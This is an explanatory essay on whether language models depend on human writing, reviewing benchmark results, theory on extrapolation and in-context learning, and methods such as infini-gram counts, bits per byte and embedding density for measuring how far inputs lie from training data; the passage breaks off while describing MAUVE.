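# Do language models depend on human writing, and how does their performance fall on unfamiliar inputs?

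## The claim that language models depend on what people have written

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and by 2026 they also write software, operate computers and prove theorems. Developers train these models on a very large amount of text, most of it written by people, such as web pages, books, transcripts and program code. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's competence depends on that text, and about what happens when a task resembles little or nothing in it.

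The gap between common and rare programming languages can be very large. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models from 2025 and early 2026 on the same 80 programming problems in different languages. In Python and JavaScript, which are common in public code archives, the best models solved all 80. In five rare languages that can in principle express the same programs, no model scored above 11.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got that score with the language's full documentation and up to five rounds of error messages, but no web access. The rare languages are also deliberately awkward to use, so a shortage of text may not be the only cause of the low scores.

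### How a model gets its abilities

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful"). The model is a neural network, a mass of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives the example of "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a tiny one. A separate program, the optimizer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error in the prediction and shifts the weights so that the actual next word becomes a little more probable. This process repeats through trillions of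 tokens.

What the optimizer pushes down is the model's average surprise,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the sum, and a token at one in a thousand adds about 10. Since L is an average over the whole text, a subject that fills one token in ten million has almost no influence on it. The optimizer gains next to nothing by getting that subject right, unless whatever works there also works on something common. Much of the disagreement about language models is really about how often that "unless" applies.

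Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and is not specifically trained to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because quiz sheets list one question after another. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on conversations and instructions, and pay people to compare its answers so that they can reward the kind people prefer. They also set it tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and reward the attempts that succeed. The model generates these attempts itself, so not all the text it learns from has to be written by people first.

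A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but it can still learn a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A model shown "sea → aes, dog → god, lamp →" can answer "pmal" without being told the rule. Sharma and Chopra tried the same thing on a larger scale by putting three solved programs in a rare language before each new problem.

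A model can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so it can reach an answer through a series of steps that no document contains.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. If that data includes a web page with a 2019 exam and its answer key, a model's perfect score on that exam may come from recalling the answers.

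### Three versions of the claim

The claim that language models depend on human writing can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

The origin version of the claim is that models first learned their abilities from text that people wrote. This is hard to deny of today's commercial models. A stronger reading is that models could not have acquired those abilities any other way. If so, a model trained only on material no person wrote should lack them, and rewarding correct answers should achieve little without a pretrained model to start from. Neither reading implies that human writing limits how capable models can become, since mathematicians also learned to read and calculate from other people's books and still went on to prove new results.

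On the coverage version of the claim, a model's accuracy on a subject rises with the amount people have written about it. Among equally hard tasks, a model should therefore do better on those that fill more of its training text, and adding text about a neglected subject should raise its score there. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, bases its whole account of language models on this idea. The "mean" in the title is a loose metaphor for the central tendency of what people have written on a topic, which models are extremely good at putting into words. The paper illustrates a drawback with the false claim that ostriches stick their heads in the sand when scared. People repeat this claim so often that a system which favours frequent statements will tend to repeat it too. Human feedback during post-training serves partly to correct such errors.

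The coverage version is difficult to test because of the phrase "equally hard". People write a lot about things that are useful or easy to explain, and little about things that are obscure or difficult, so a model may score low on a rare subject because little was written about it or because the subject is hard. The coverage version is also compatible with rapid progress, since models could improve at everything from one year to the next and still do worst on whatever people wrote about least.

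The strongest version of the claim is the limit version, which holds that models cannot go beyond what people wrote or recombinations of it. If this is true, performance should reach a limit that more text of the same kind and larger models would not raise. A single clear counterexample would refute the limit version, whereas the coverage version is compatible with many exceptions. But what counts as a counterexample depends heavily on what "recombinations" means. Every new proof consists of old symbols and mostly of old lemmas, and people disagree about what would count as more than a recombination.

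The 80 programming problems show how much these versions differ. A correct program in a rare language is almost purely a recombination of a known algorithm and a documented set of commands. The limit version alone doesn't explain why the models failed. Their failure fits the coverage version much better, and it suggests that a model can also do badly on tasks well within the supposed limit.

### Why this is a different question from symbol grounding

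The dependence claim is about where a model's abilities came from and how often it gets things right. It resembles an older dispute about grounding, which concerns what a model's words mean. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with a dictionary. It explains words only through other words, so someone who knows none of them could never learn from it what any of them refers to. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models are in this position, because training on the form of text alone cannot supply meaning. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) surveys the arguments on both sides. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, holds that a network which predicts text well is learning a model of the world. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher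 Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Their statement is partly a forecast about performance, which makes the two disputes easy to confuse. But a program could prove a new theorem even if its words referred to nothing, and a robot with eyes and hands, whose words did refer to things, could still be very bad at a board game it had never seen.

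### Who holds which version

Jeremy Howard, whose work in 2018 helped to establish pretraining, holds something close to the limit version. In a podcast interview released in March 2026, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, he argued that models do not really extrapolate outside their training distribution, meaning the mix of texts and tasks on which developers trained them. But he thinks this mix is so vast, and its parts can be combined in so many ways, that nobody yet knows how much models can do by combining them. *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects lightly edited excerpts in which Howard estimates that a model types about 90% of his new code. He also says that several times a day he sees models go from brilliant to "worse than stupid" when his research involves something new to them.

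Howard's argument is an analogy with curve fitting. A flexible curve fitted to points between 0 and 1 will pass close to any new point in that range, but at 3 it may be far off. He thinks a language model is the same sort of object in many more dimensions. But how a fitted curve behaves far from the data depends on its form, and a straight line fitted to points that obey a straight-line law is still right at 3,000. The question is therefore whether training ever learns the rule behind the examples, which the analogy can't settle. Howard softens the claim a moment later, saying that such a model can go outside its data but "won't do it well".

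Howard's best evidence is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, that Anthropic had its model Claude write. Anthropic presented it as original work because Claude wrote it in a different language, Rust, with no access to existing compiler code. Howard replied that the training data had included existing compilers many times over, and that moving one into Rust is a change of style. He reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler foundation LLVM, found in Claude's code one of his own design decisions, which he now considers a mistake and which no other compiler shares. This is strong evidence of borrowing, but it comes from a field with a great deal of material to borrow from, so it doesn't show what models do where there is little.

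Mitchell's complaint is about reliability. At a 2024 conference covered in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, she described "doing the right thing in a new situation" as the core of understanding. One of her examples is a letter puzzle that asks what ijkl becomes if abcd becomes abce. People answer ijkm, and they can also solve the puzzle with a reshuffled alphabet because they apply the same idea of the next letter. Mitchell wants models to do the same. In her 2026 essay, she writes that current systems still "struggle with tasks that differ sufficiently from their training data", and attributes this to their learning as passive predictors without bodies, curiosity or any stake in the outcome. She has never ruled out that machines might come to understand in some other way.

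On LessWrong, the same worry is often expressed through psychology's distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the capacity to reason through an unfamiliar problem. Proponents argue that training builds crystallized intelligence very efficiently, so a model can do very well on a university entrance exam and still be mediocre at many jobs that people with the same score do well. They mostly reject the idea that models are mere parrots and treat the two kinds of intelligence as ends of a scale. They expect progress to be fastest where companies can generate training data cheaply, as in coding, mathematics and digital games, and slower elsewhere. Their claim is that a model's abilities depend on what its training data covers, including the data used in post-training. Even advocates are tentative about this.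 One gave only about a 20% chance that the problem would seriously slow AI down, and noted that models had become much better at chess although the amount of chess in their training text had probably changed little.

Those who reply to Howard and Mitchell, including several commenters in the LessWrong discussion, mostly accept that models get worse as tasks become less familiar, but deny that there is a hard limit. One commenter argues that anything other than a lookup table extrapolates a little, even if it only changes the tense of a memorized sentence, and thinks that models now extrapolate further on average than they used to. Another observes that people also do poorly outside their own experience. A problem sits unsolved for years, and then three groups solve it almost at once because the last missing idea has just been published. If discovery usually works this way, saying that models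 recombine existing ideas is not a criticism, and the useful comparison is how many of the missing ideas a model can supply itself.

Results in mathematics have since changed this argument considerably. *Mean Articulation Machines* places new scientific breakthroughs "currently out of reach" of language models because of their architecture, and in March 2026 Howard could still report mathematicians' opinion that AI solutions came from combining closely related results. In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the latest AI proofs extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). But he doubted that models surpassed all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed should then have produced a flood of results. Eight weeks later OpenAI released 372 results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem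 about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that proof for years, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson responded to the news under the deliberately ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which refers to a dismissive nickname for language models from 2021.

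A defender of the limit version can still answer that these proofs recombine existing mathematics at some deep level. A participant in the LessWrong discussion had already objected to this kind of reply. If "inside the training distribution" includes everything people have written and everything that could be formed from it by arbitrarily abstract recombination, it is hard to name anything outside it. Anyone can say after a failure that the model must have left the training distribution, but "this explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance". The same commenter suggested that many failures instead happen because the model lacks information about the problem that the user has but didn't think to type in.

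## What "outside the training distribution" means and what theory predicts

Howard claims that models do badly outside their training distribution, but whether that is true depends a good deal on what "outside" means. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it. That definition covers several very different situations, and a model that performs well in one may fail in another.

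### Ways for an input to be unfamiliar

Some information appears in the training data, but only rarely. Suppose a single web page describes a village church, and a user asks when its tower was built. The answer was in the training text, but the model may not have learned it, because storing such a rare fact would have reduced the training loss very little. Other information is missing from the training data, such as an event from after training ended or a company's private software library. The model then needs the information in its prompt or a way to look it up.

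Many requests are new combinations of familiar parts, like a sonnet about the depreciation of forklift trucks. Ten thousand topics, a thousand kinds of document and a thousand styles make ten billion combinations, most of which nobody has written. An input can also be longer than anything in the training data. A model trained on many sums of ten-digit numbers may be asked to add sixty-digit numbers, which requires applying the same rule many more times in a row without error.

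Finally, a familiar-looking input can come with a changed rule. Suppose it is 18:00 on a planet whose day lasts 20 hours, and someone asks what time it will be in five hours. Nearly every similar question in the training text has the answer 23:00, but the correct answer here is 3:00. Familiarity with such questions hurts performance here, because the usual answer is wrong.

A changed rule also differs mathematically from the other cases. If p(x) is how often the training distribution produces an input x, and p(y | x) is how often y is the answer to x, then rare, absent, recombined and overlong inputs all have a low or zero p(x), but the right answer to any x stays the same. A changed rule alters p(y | x). Real tests often mix these cases. For example, the rare programming languages in which models scored badly involve both scarce text and new combinations.

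### A limit on the damage

The best-known theorem about such changes is older than today's language models. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier that learned from one source of data will also work on another. Think of a spam filter that learned from office e-mail and now has to sort students' e-mail. If one leaves out the corrections for limited samples, their bound is

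$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda,$$

where h is the filter, S the office mail (the source), T the student mail (the target) and ε the share of messages that the filter gets wrong. The last term, λ, is the error of the best single rule for both: add up each possible filter's error on office mail and on student mail, and take the smallest total. The middle term measures divergence. Take any two filters that the learning method could have produced, and work out how often they disagree on office mail and how often on student mail. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of filters shows.

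Suppose the filter gets 2% of office mail wrong. The pair of filters with the largest gap disagrees on 5% of office mail and 35% of student mail, which makes the divergence term 0.30. The best single filter would get 1% of office mail and 3% of student mail wrong, so λ is 0.04. The filter's error on student mail is then at most 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.04, or 36%.

On student mail, the filter can be wrong only where the best single filter is also wrong (3%) or where the two disagree. On office mail they disagree at most 3% of the time, because at least one must be wrong whenever they do. The disagreement can be at most 30 percentage points higher on student mail, or 33%, and adding the 3% gives a maximum error of 36%.

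The true error could still be 2%, or zero. It reaches 36% only if the filter differs from the best one in the most damaging way, which the theorem can't determine. For a large neural network, the bound is usually useless. A network flexible enough to fit almost anything could learn either of two rules that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. This pushes the divergence term to 1, so the bound allows an error of 100%. Training is more likely to produce some of these rules than others, but predicting the error would require knowing which ones.

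When the rules change, the problem can be a large λ instead. If two tasks have exactly the same inputs, the divergence is zero. But if their correct answers differ on 40% of those inputs, any single rule gets each of those inputs wrong on at least one task, so λ is at least 0.4. Language models can avoid this problem because a prompt can state the rule. "The day lasts 20 hours" is part of the input, so one rule that uses the stated length of the day can answer both clock questions correctly. But on ordinary text that rule does no better than one that always uses 24 hours, so training does little to favor it unless similar instructions appear elsewhere in the training data.

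### What a prompt selects among

How a model uses such an instruction, or a few worked examples, is the subject of a theory by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model that predicts them well has to work out what kind of document it is in the middle of. Xie and colleagues call the hidden thing that the parts of a document share a concept. They propose that a prompt full of examples works like the opening of a document, from which the model infers the concept and carries on:

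$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c} p(\text{answer}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt}),\qquad p(c\mid\text{prompt})\propto p(\text{prompt}\mid c)\,p(c).$$

Here c ranges over the concepts, or tasks, in the training data, and p(c) is the prior weight of each, roughly how common it was. On this account, examples in the prompt select a task the model learned in training rather than teach it a new one. To test the idea, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset with this structure. After training on it, both transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type, learned from examples in the prompt. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as results that depended on the order of the examples and that were sometimes better with no examples than with a few.

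Suppose the right task has a million times less prior weight than a common task that looks similar, and each example fits the right task ten times better. No single example rules out the common task, because real text contains mistakes and any example might be one. After three examples, the odds still favour the common task by a thousand to one, and the model confidently solves the wrong problem. After six, the odds are even, and after eight, the right task has about 99% of the weight. If its prior weight were exactly zero, no number of examples would help.

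The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether a task that appears in no document has zero weight. It does if c ranges only over tasks in the training text. If the network can build tasks out of parts, "reverse the word, then translate it" gets some weight even if no document contains it. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on classes of function absent from their pretraining, which favours the view that unseen tasks can have some weight.

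The theory may also be only roughly right about real models. A Bayesian learner's present forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts it would make after the next example, weighted by how likely it thinks each possible example is. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert knowledge, reports a test in which language models broke this rule. The calculation above is therefore a better guide to the direction of errors than to how many examples a model will need.

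### Nearly every new point is an extrapolation

Howard's comparison with curve fitting works because data points on a line have an obvious inside, the range between the smallest and the largest. In more dimensions, the usual equivalent is the convex hull, which on a flat sheet is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use the standard definition, which counts a new point as an interpolation if it lies inside the hull or on its edge, and as an extrapolation otherwise. They show that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points are almost never interpolations.

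Their starting point is a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Scatter N points evenly at random in a ball with d dimensions and add one more. As d grows, the chance that the new point lies inside the hull of the others goes to 1 if N is above

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions this threshold is about 11 trillion points, and for 200 it is more than 10²⁷. A point is outside as soon as it goes beyond all the others in a single direction, and a space with many dimensions has an enormous number of directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a related reason, which is that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius.

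The same is true of real data. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained network's representations of photographs, each a list of 512 numbers, and kept a random subset of the numbers. With 10 numbers per photograph, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. It doesn't help if the data lie along a simple curve, because the chance that a new point falls inside the hull depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the curve.

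Image classifiers work well on new photographs even though these fall outside the hull, so a model doesn't fail just because an input is outside it. The claim that "models can only interpolate" is therefore false in the geometric sense. When Howard calls Claude's C compiler an interpolation between Rust code and existing compilers, he must mean something looser, like mixing known things, and there is no theorem about how far that can go.

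An input's distance from the training data may still matter, even if being outside the hull doesn't. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds all the test images outside the hull of the training images, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain well-behaved functions of infinitely many variables. With one variable, the error can shrink exponentially fast on familiar inputs, but stable extrapolation means accepting a much slower, algebraic rate. With infinitely many variables, the rate is algebraic even on familiar inputs, and it can stay algebraic under extrapolation, though it may be lower. Extrapolation can therefore slow the rate by relatively less in high dimensions. These proofs assume a lot about the function and are not about language models, but Howard's picture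 of a curve disappearing in wild directions comes from the one-dimensional case.

### The novelty horizon

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) also use the convex hull to argue for a hard limit on language models. They hold that a task is beyond this horizon, and that a model cannot reliably do it, if it needs an output outside the convex hull of the training data's support (everything that has a non-zero probability in those data), if it needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode, or if it is about things that first became known after training ended.

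Most of this is true by definition, because Kimuya and colleagues treat "beyond the horizon" and "the model cannot reliably do it" as equivalent. They justify this by describing a language model as a statistical interpolator. But if we take the hull literally, nearly every new sentence is beyond the horizon, including millions that models handle every day. The support of the training data also doesn't limit what a model can output in principle, because at each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability. Its reliability depends on how much probability it puts on a correct output, which the support doesn't determine.

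Kimuya and colleagues also had a model of the GPT-5.2 class write a program to generate measurements from a short circuit with diodes in it, and compared the results with measurements from a real circuit. In the real data, separate noisy sensors measure voltage and current, so Ohm's law holds only approximately, with a typical discrepancy of about 0.006 ohms. When the model got only the nominal voltages and currents, the discrepancy in its data was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the other. A version with the full experimental procedure did no better. Its data had extreme outliers, and all its voltages were below 0.3 volts, too low for the interesting effect of the diodes to start.

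The second failure is more informative, since someone who has never seen an apparatus can only guess at its noise. But the study covers only one class of model and one circuit, which Kimuya and colleagues chose because they think it meets all three conditions at once. The result can't show which condition caused the failure, or whether any of them did, since a badly written simulation would fail in the same way.

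The argument applies least well to models with tools. Kimuya and colleagues accept that a model which calls a circuit simulator could meet the first condition, but say that it "would no longer be a pure LLM". As of late 2026, developers routinely give models web search and the ability to run code, so users can learn fairly little about the systems they use from a limit on "pure" models.

### Errors that build up

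Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes a more careful argument, which doesn't depend on the training data at all. He starts from a ceiling on reliability,

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y, in bits, and I(X;Y) is how many of those bits the prompt X resolves. Suppose eight different reports are equally likely to be what a manager wants, which makes 3 bits of uncertainty, and the request narrows them down to two. It has then supplied 2 of the 3 bits, and the ceiling is two thirds. No model can beat it, because the missing bit isn't in the prompt. Retrieval, tools or a clarifying question can supply the bit and raise the ceiling to 1. Where the right output depends on taste, as in creative writing, part of the gap is permanent.

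For proofs, arithmetic and completely specified programs, the ceiling is already 1, meaning that no information is missing. This removes one possible obstacle to new mathematics but doesn't guarantee success, because mathematicians can have all the information they need and still search for a proof for a century.

Majumdar then turns to errors during generation, where each new token depends on the earlier ones, including the wrong ones. If every step carries at least a probability ε of a ruinous error, the chance of an acceptable output of L tokens is at most

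$$\gamma(L)\,e^{-\varepsilon L},$$

where γ(L) is a factor no greater than 1 that accounts for the way early errors cause later ones. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this allows at most a 37% chance of success for 1,000 tokens, and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

This argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that the error rate never falls below some minimum above zero and that later tokens never undo an earlier error. The second is often false for a model that writes a chain of thought, since it can correct a mistake and still reach the right answer. It also fails for a model that runs its program against tests. If such a model writes its 10,000 tokens in 100 blocks, with a perfect checker inspecting each block and up to five independent tries per block, its chance of finishing without an error is about 99.9% at the same error rate as before.

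Majumdar shows that a checker that repairs errors slows the decay. He expects this to help with code, where mistakes are mostly local and a program can find them early, and much less with a poem, whose quality depends on lines not yet written. Mathematics in a proof checker is an extreme case of checkable work. To have a 50% chance of writing 17.4 million lines in one pass without a mistake, a model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines. Lean, a proof checker, rejects faulty steps, so a model doesn't have to get the whole proof right in one pass.

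The same formula has a consequence for unfamiliar inputs that Majumdar doesn't discuss. Suppose the error rate is one in 10,000 tokens on familiar material and one in 1,000 on unfamiliar material. Without any repair, and ignoring γ, the chance that a 3,000-token answer succeeds drops from 74% to 5%. Kimuya and colleagues predict that performance declines gently up to the horizon and collapses beyond it, but in long answers a modest loss of accuracy per token can also look like a collapse, so a steep drop alone is weak evidence for a boundary.

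### Predicting failures in advance

Such boundaries are open to an objection that a commenter raised under *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*: blaming the training distribution for failures explains nothing unless one can predict them beforehand. The commenter is not an LLM enthusiast and, after many years of programming, recently stopped using coding assistants.

The novelty horizon is a clear case of this problem. Kimuya and colleagues say that anyone who claims a future model has crossed it must show a fundamental change in design, "not merely improved benchmark scores" on tasks still inside the horizon. By this rule, any task an ordinary model succeeds at counts as having been inside the horizon all along.

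Others in the discussion also disagreed about simple cases. One offered learning a new board game at a friend's house as an example of going out-of-distribution. Another thought this was within the distribution, because the pieces and rules resemble those of other games, and made the testable prediction that Claude could manage a simple mixture of chess, checkers, shogi and go. This commenter suggested a better example was *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around.

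To make Howard's claim testable, researchers have to specify in which respect the inputs are unusual and choose a measure of how unusual they are before anyone sees the scores. Embeddings, or the probability a model assigns to a text, can serve as rough measures. Researchers also need a comparison task that is equally difficult but common in the training data. They should predict the size of the drop in performance, or at least its shape, since nearly everyone already agrees that performance will drop.

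The model must have the same information and tools throughout the comparison. The objector attributes the failures to a lack of context, which would often lead a model to do the wrong task competently. The Bayesian account predicts the same result when a prompt contains too little evidence. Researchers can separate this explanation from Howard's by giving the model everything a capable newcomer would need. If the failures then disappear, the model was missing information. If they persist on the unfamiliar task but not on the equally hard familiar one, that supports Howard's explanation. Another participant built a private test in which models first experiment with three unknown tools and then have to use them. The software around the model explained nearly all the differences in score, so a comparison that lets this software vary may end up measuring the software's effect.

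## How to measure distance from the training data and the loss of performance

The most direct way to measure an input's unfamiliarity is to look for it in the training data. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models because the data are secret. But some organisations publish the text they train on, and researchers can search these open corpora for a phrase or use a model to estimate how far a new text is from them. These methods can rank the same inputs differently, so a claim that accuracy falls with distance means little unless the reader knows how distance was measured.

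### Counting phrases

Reading through trillions of tokens for every new phrase would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted entries are "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another, so a program only has to find the first and the last to count them. The word "the" begins the last two entries, so its count is 2. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total. On one with 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

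*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 46 terabytes of text, including three snapshots of the web from early 2025. Its compressed index takes up less than half as much space as the text, while the older index was several times larger than its text. The compressed index is slower, though, and counting a string of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

Whoever counts phrases has to decide how long a phrase to look for. The word "ostrich" is common, but most fifteen-word sentences about ostriches have a count of zero, including very dull ones. Liu and colleagues let the corpus decide. They take the longest ending s of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and estimate the probability of the next token w as

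$$P(w)=\frac{\text{count}(s\,w)}{\text{count}(s)}.$$

If the last six tokens of a prompt occur 40 times in the corpus, but the last seven never do, the method uses the 40 occurrences. If 30 of them continue with "College", it gives "College" a probability of 75%. Liu and colleagues tested this method on human text after removing overlapping documents from the corpus. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, and the median match was only six tokens long. Nearly all text is therefore made up of short pieces that also occur in the corpus, so a high count for a short phrase is weak evidence that a model has seen anything like the task.

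A count of zero is also weak evidence that an idea is missing from the training data, because the search matches exact strings, not ideas. "How do I sort a list?" and "What's the way to put these items in order?" mean nearly the same thing but have no words in common. For short strings with many uses, the count can be too high. The count for "24" includes bus routes, birthdays and prices, so it is a poor guide to how much arithmetic with 24 is in the training data.

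Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, reduce the comparison between a corpus and a test to single words. If Q(w) is a word's share of the test and P(w) its share of the corpus, their measure is the cross-entropy

$$H(Q,P)=-\sum_{w}Q(w)\log_2 P(w),$$

in bits per word. Suppose a tiny test consists half of "the" and half of "osmosis". In one corpus "the" makes up one word in 16 (4 bits) and "osmosis" about one in a million (20 bits), so the cross-entropy is 12 bits. In a corpus of science textbooks where "osmosis" is 16 times as common, it costs 16 bits and the average falls to 10. This measure needs no model and is very cheap, but "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same value. Kim and colleagues report that it doesn't rank corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English.

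### Bits per byte

Another way to estimate how familiar a text is to a trained model is to measure how badly the model predicts it. The average surprise per token is a flawed measure of this, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a text of 20 bytes (20 characters in plain English) forms five tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2. The surprises are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 bits, or 8 in total. Perplexity, the most common way to report surprise, is 2 to the power of the average surprise per token, here 2^(8/5) or about 3. If another model splits the same text into eight tokens and its total surprise is also 8 bits, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the text no better. Dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes removes the difference, since both models have 8/20 = 0.4 bits per byte.

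*The Pile*, a large open training corpus, uses this unit for its tests. For a loss ℓ per token in natural logarithms, which is what most training software reports, *The Pile* (2021) gives the conversion as

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\cdot\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}.$$

OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer produces 0.293 tokens per byte on that corpus, so a loss of 2.5 nats per token equals 3.61 bits per token, or 1.06 bits per byte.

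Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, even for a model that has seen plenty of both. The largest GPT-3 model needed 0.56 bits per byte for program code from GitHub and 0.62 for ordinary web text, which would suggest that code was the more familiar of the two. But a much smaller model trained on *The Pile*, which contains both, needed 0.56 for code and 0.99 for web text. Code is full of repetition and fixed syntax, so a model that knows it well should find it far easier than web text. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

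$$(0.56-0.62)-(0.56-0.99)=0.37$$

bits per byte by which code was harder for GPT-3 than its nature explains. This correction reverses the conclusion, and it fits what one would expect of a model that had learned mostly from web pages and books. It is still only a rough correction, because some kinds of text may benefit more than others from a larger model.

Surprise can also be low for text that nobody would write. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, made a program that repeatedly lists the 64 most common tokens of a corpus in order. GPT-2 gave the result a perplexity of 29.4, against 56.9 for real text from that corpus, because a loop is easy to predict once it has begun. They were criticizing the use of perplexity to grade text generators, but the same problem arises when it is used to measure familiarity. A random password is about as surprising as text can be,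 yet "copy this password" is an easy and familiar request. Bits per byte measure how unusual the text is, but the task can be much more or less unusual than its text.

### Neighbours in embedding space

To catch similarity of meaning, researchers turn each text into an embedding and measure the angle between two of them. The cosine of that angle is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little to do with each other. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, who wanted to know how crowded the area around a given research paper is, combines the similarities s to its k nearest neighbours into a density score,

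$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\!\left(\frac{s_j-1}{\tau}\right).$$

An identical neighbour adds 1 to the sum, and the contribution shrinks as similarity falls. The bandwidth τ sets how quickly it shrinks.

In an example with k = 3, one text has a very close neighbour and two distant ones, with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and another has three fairly close neighbours at 0.75. With τ = 0.05, the very close neighbour contributes exp(−2) = 0.135 and the distant ones almost nothing, so the first text scores 0.135/3 = 0.045. The second scores exp(−5) = 0.007, about a seventh as much. With τ = 0.2, the first text's neighbours contribute 0.607, 0.082 and 0.082, for a score of 0.257, while the second text scores exp(−1.25) = 0.287 and now counts as more familiar. The choice of τ therefore reflects an assumption about whether one very similar document or several roughly similar ones help a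 model more. Zampa avoids committing to either assumption by using six values of τ from 0.05 to 0.2, with k = 100 and about 1.7 million abstracts. He then subtracts the mean of all documents and divides by their standard deviation, so a score of 1 means that a document's neighbourhood is one standard deviation more crowded than average.

Texts with similar embeddings often share only a topic. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for near neighbours of programming problems, and had another model judge which pairs posed the same problem. Among the closest 0.1% of matches, almost none of the pairs at the lower similarities posed the same problem, but 60–85% of those with similarities above 0.8 did. They also trained Olmo 3 further on the texts nearest to the questions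 of a reasoning test. None of these texts posed the same problem as the question it was matched to, and the model's accuracy on the test barely changed. So at moderate similarities, a high density score can mean that people wrote a lot about the subject but nothing that would help with the task.

### Comparing two sets of prompts

The measures so far can score one text at a time. A company may also want to know whether this month's prompts, taken together, differ from the ones it trained on. One score for this is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) developed to compare machine-written text with human text. A program embeds every text from both sets, sorts the embeddings into clusters (500 by default), and counts what share of each set falls into each cluster. This gives two lists of shares, P and Q.

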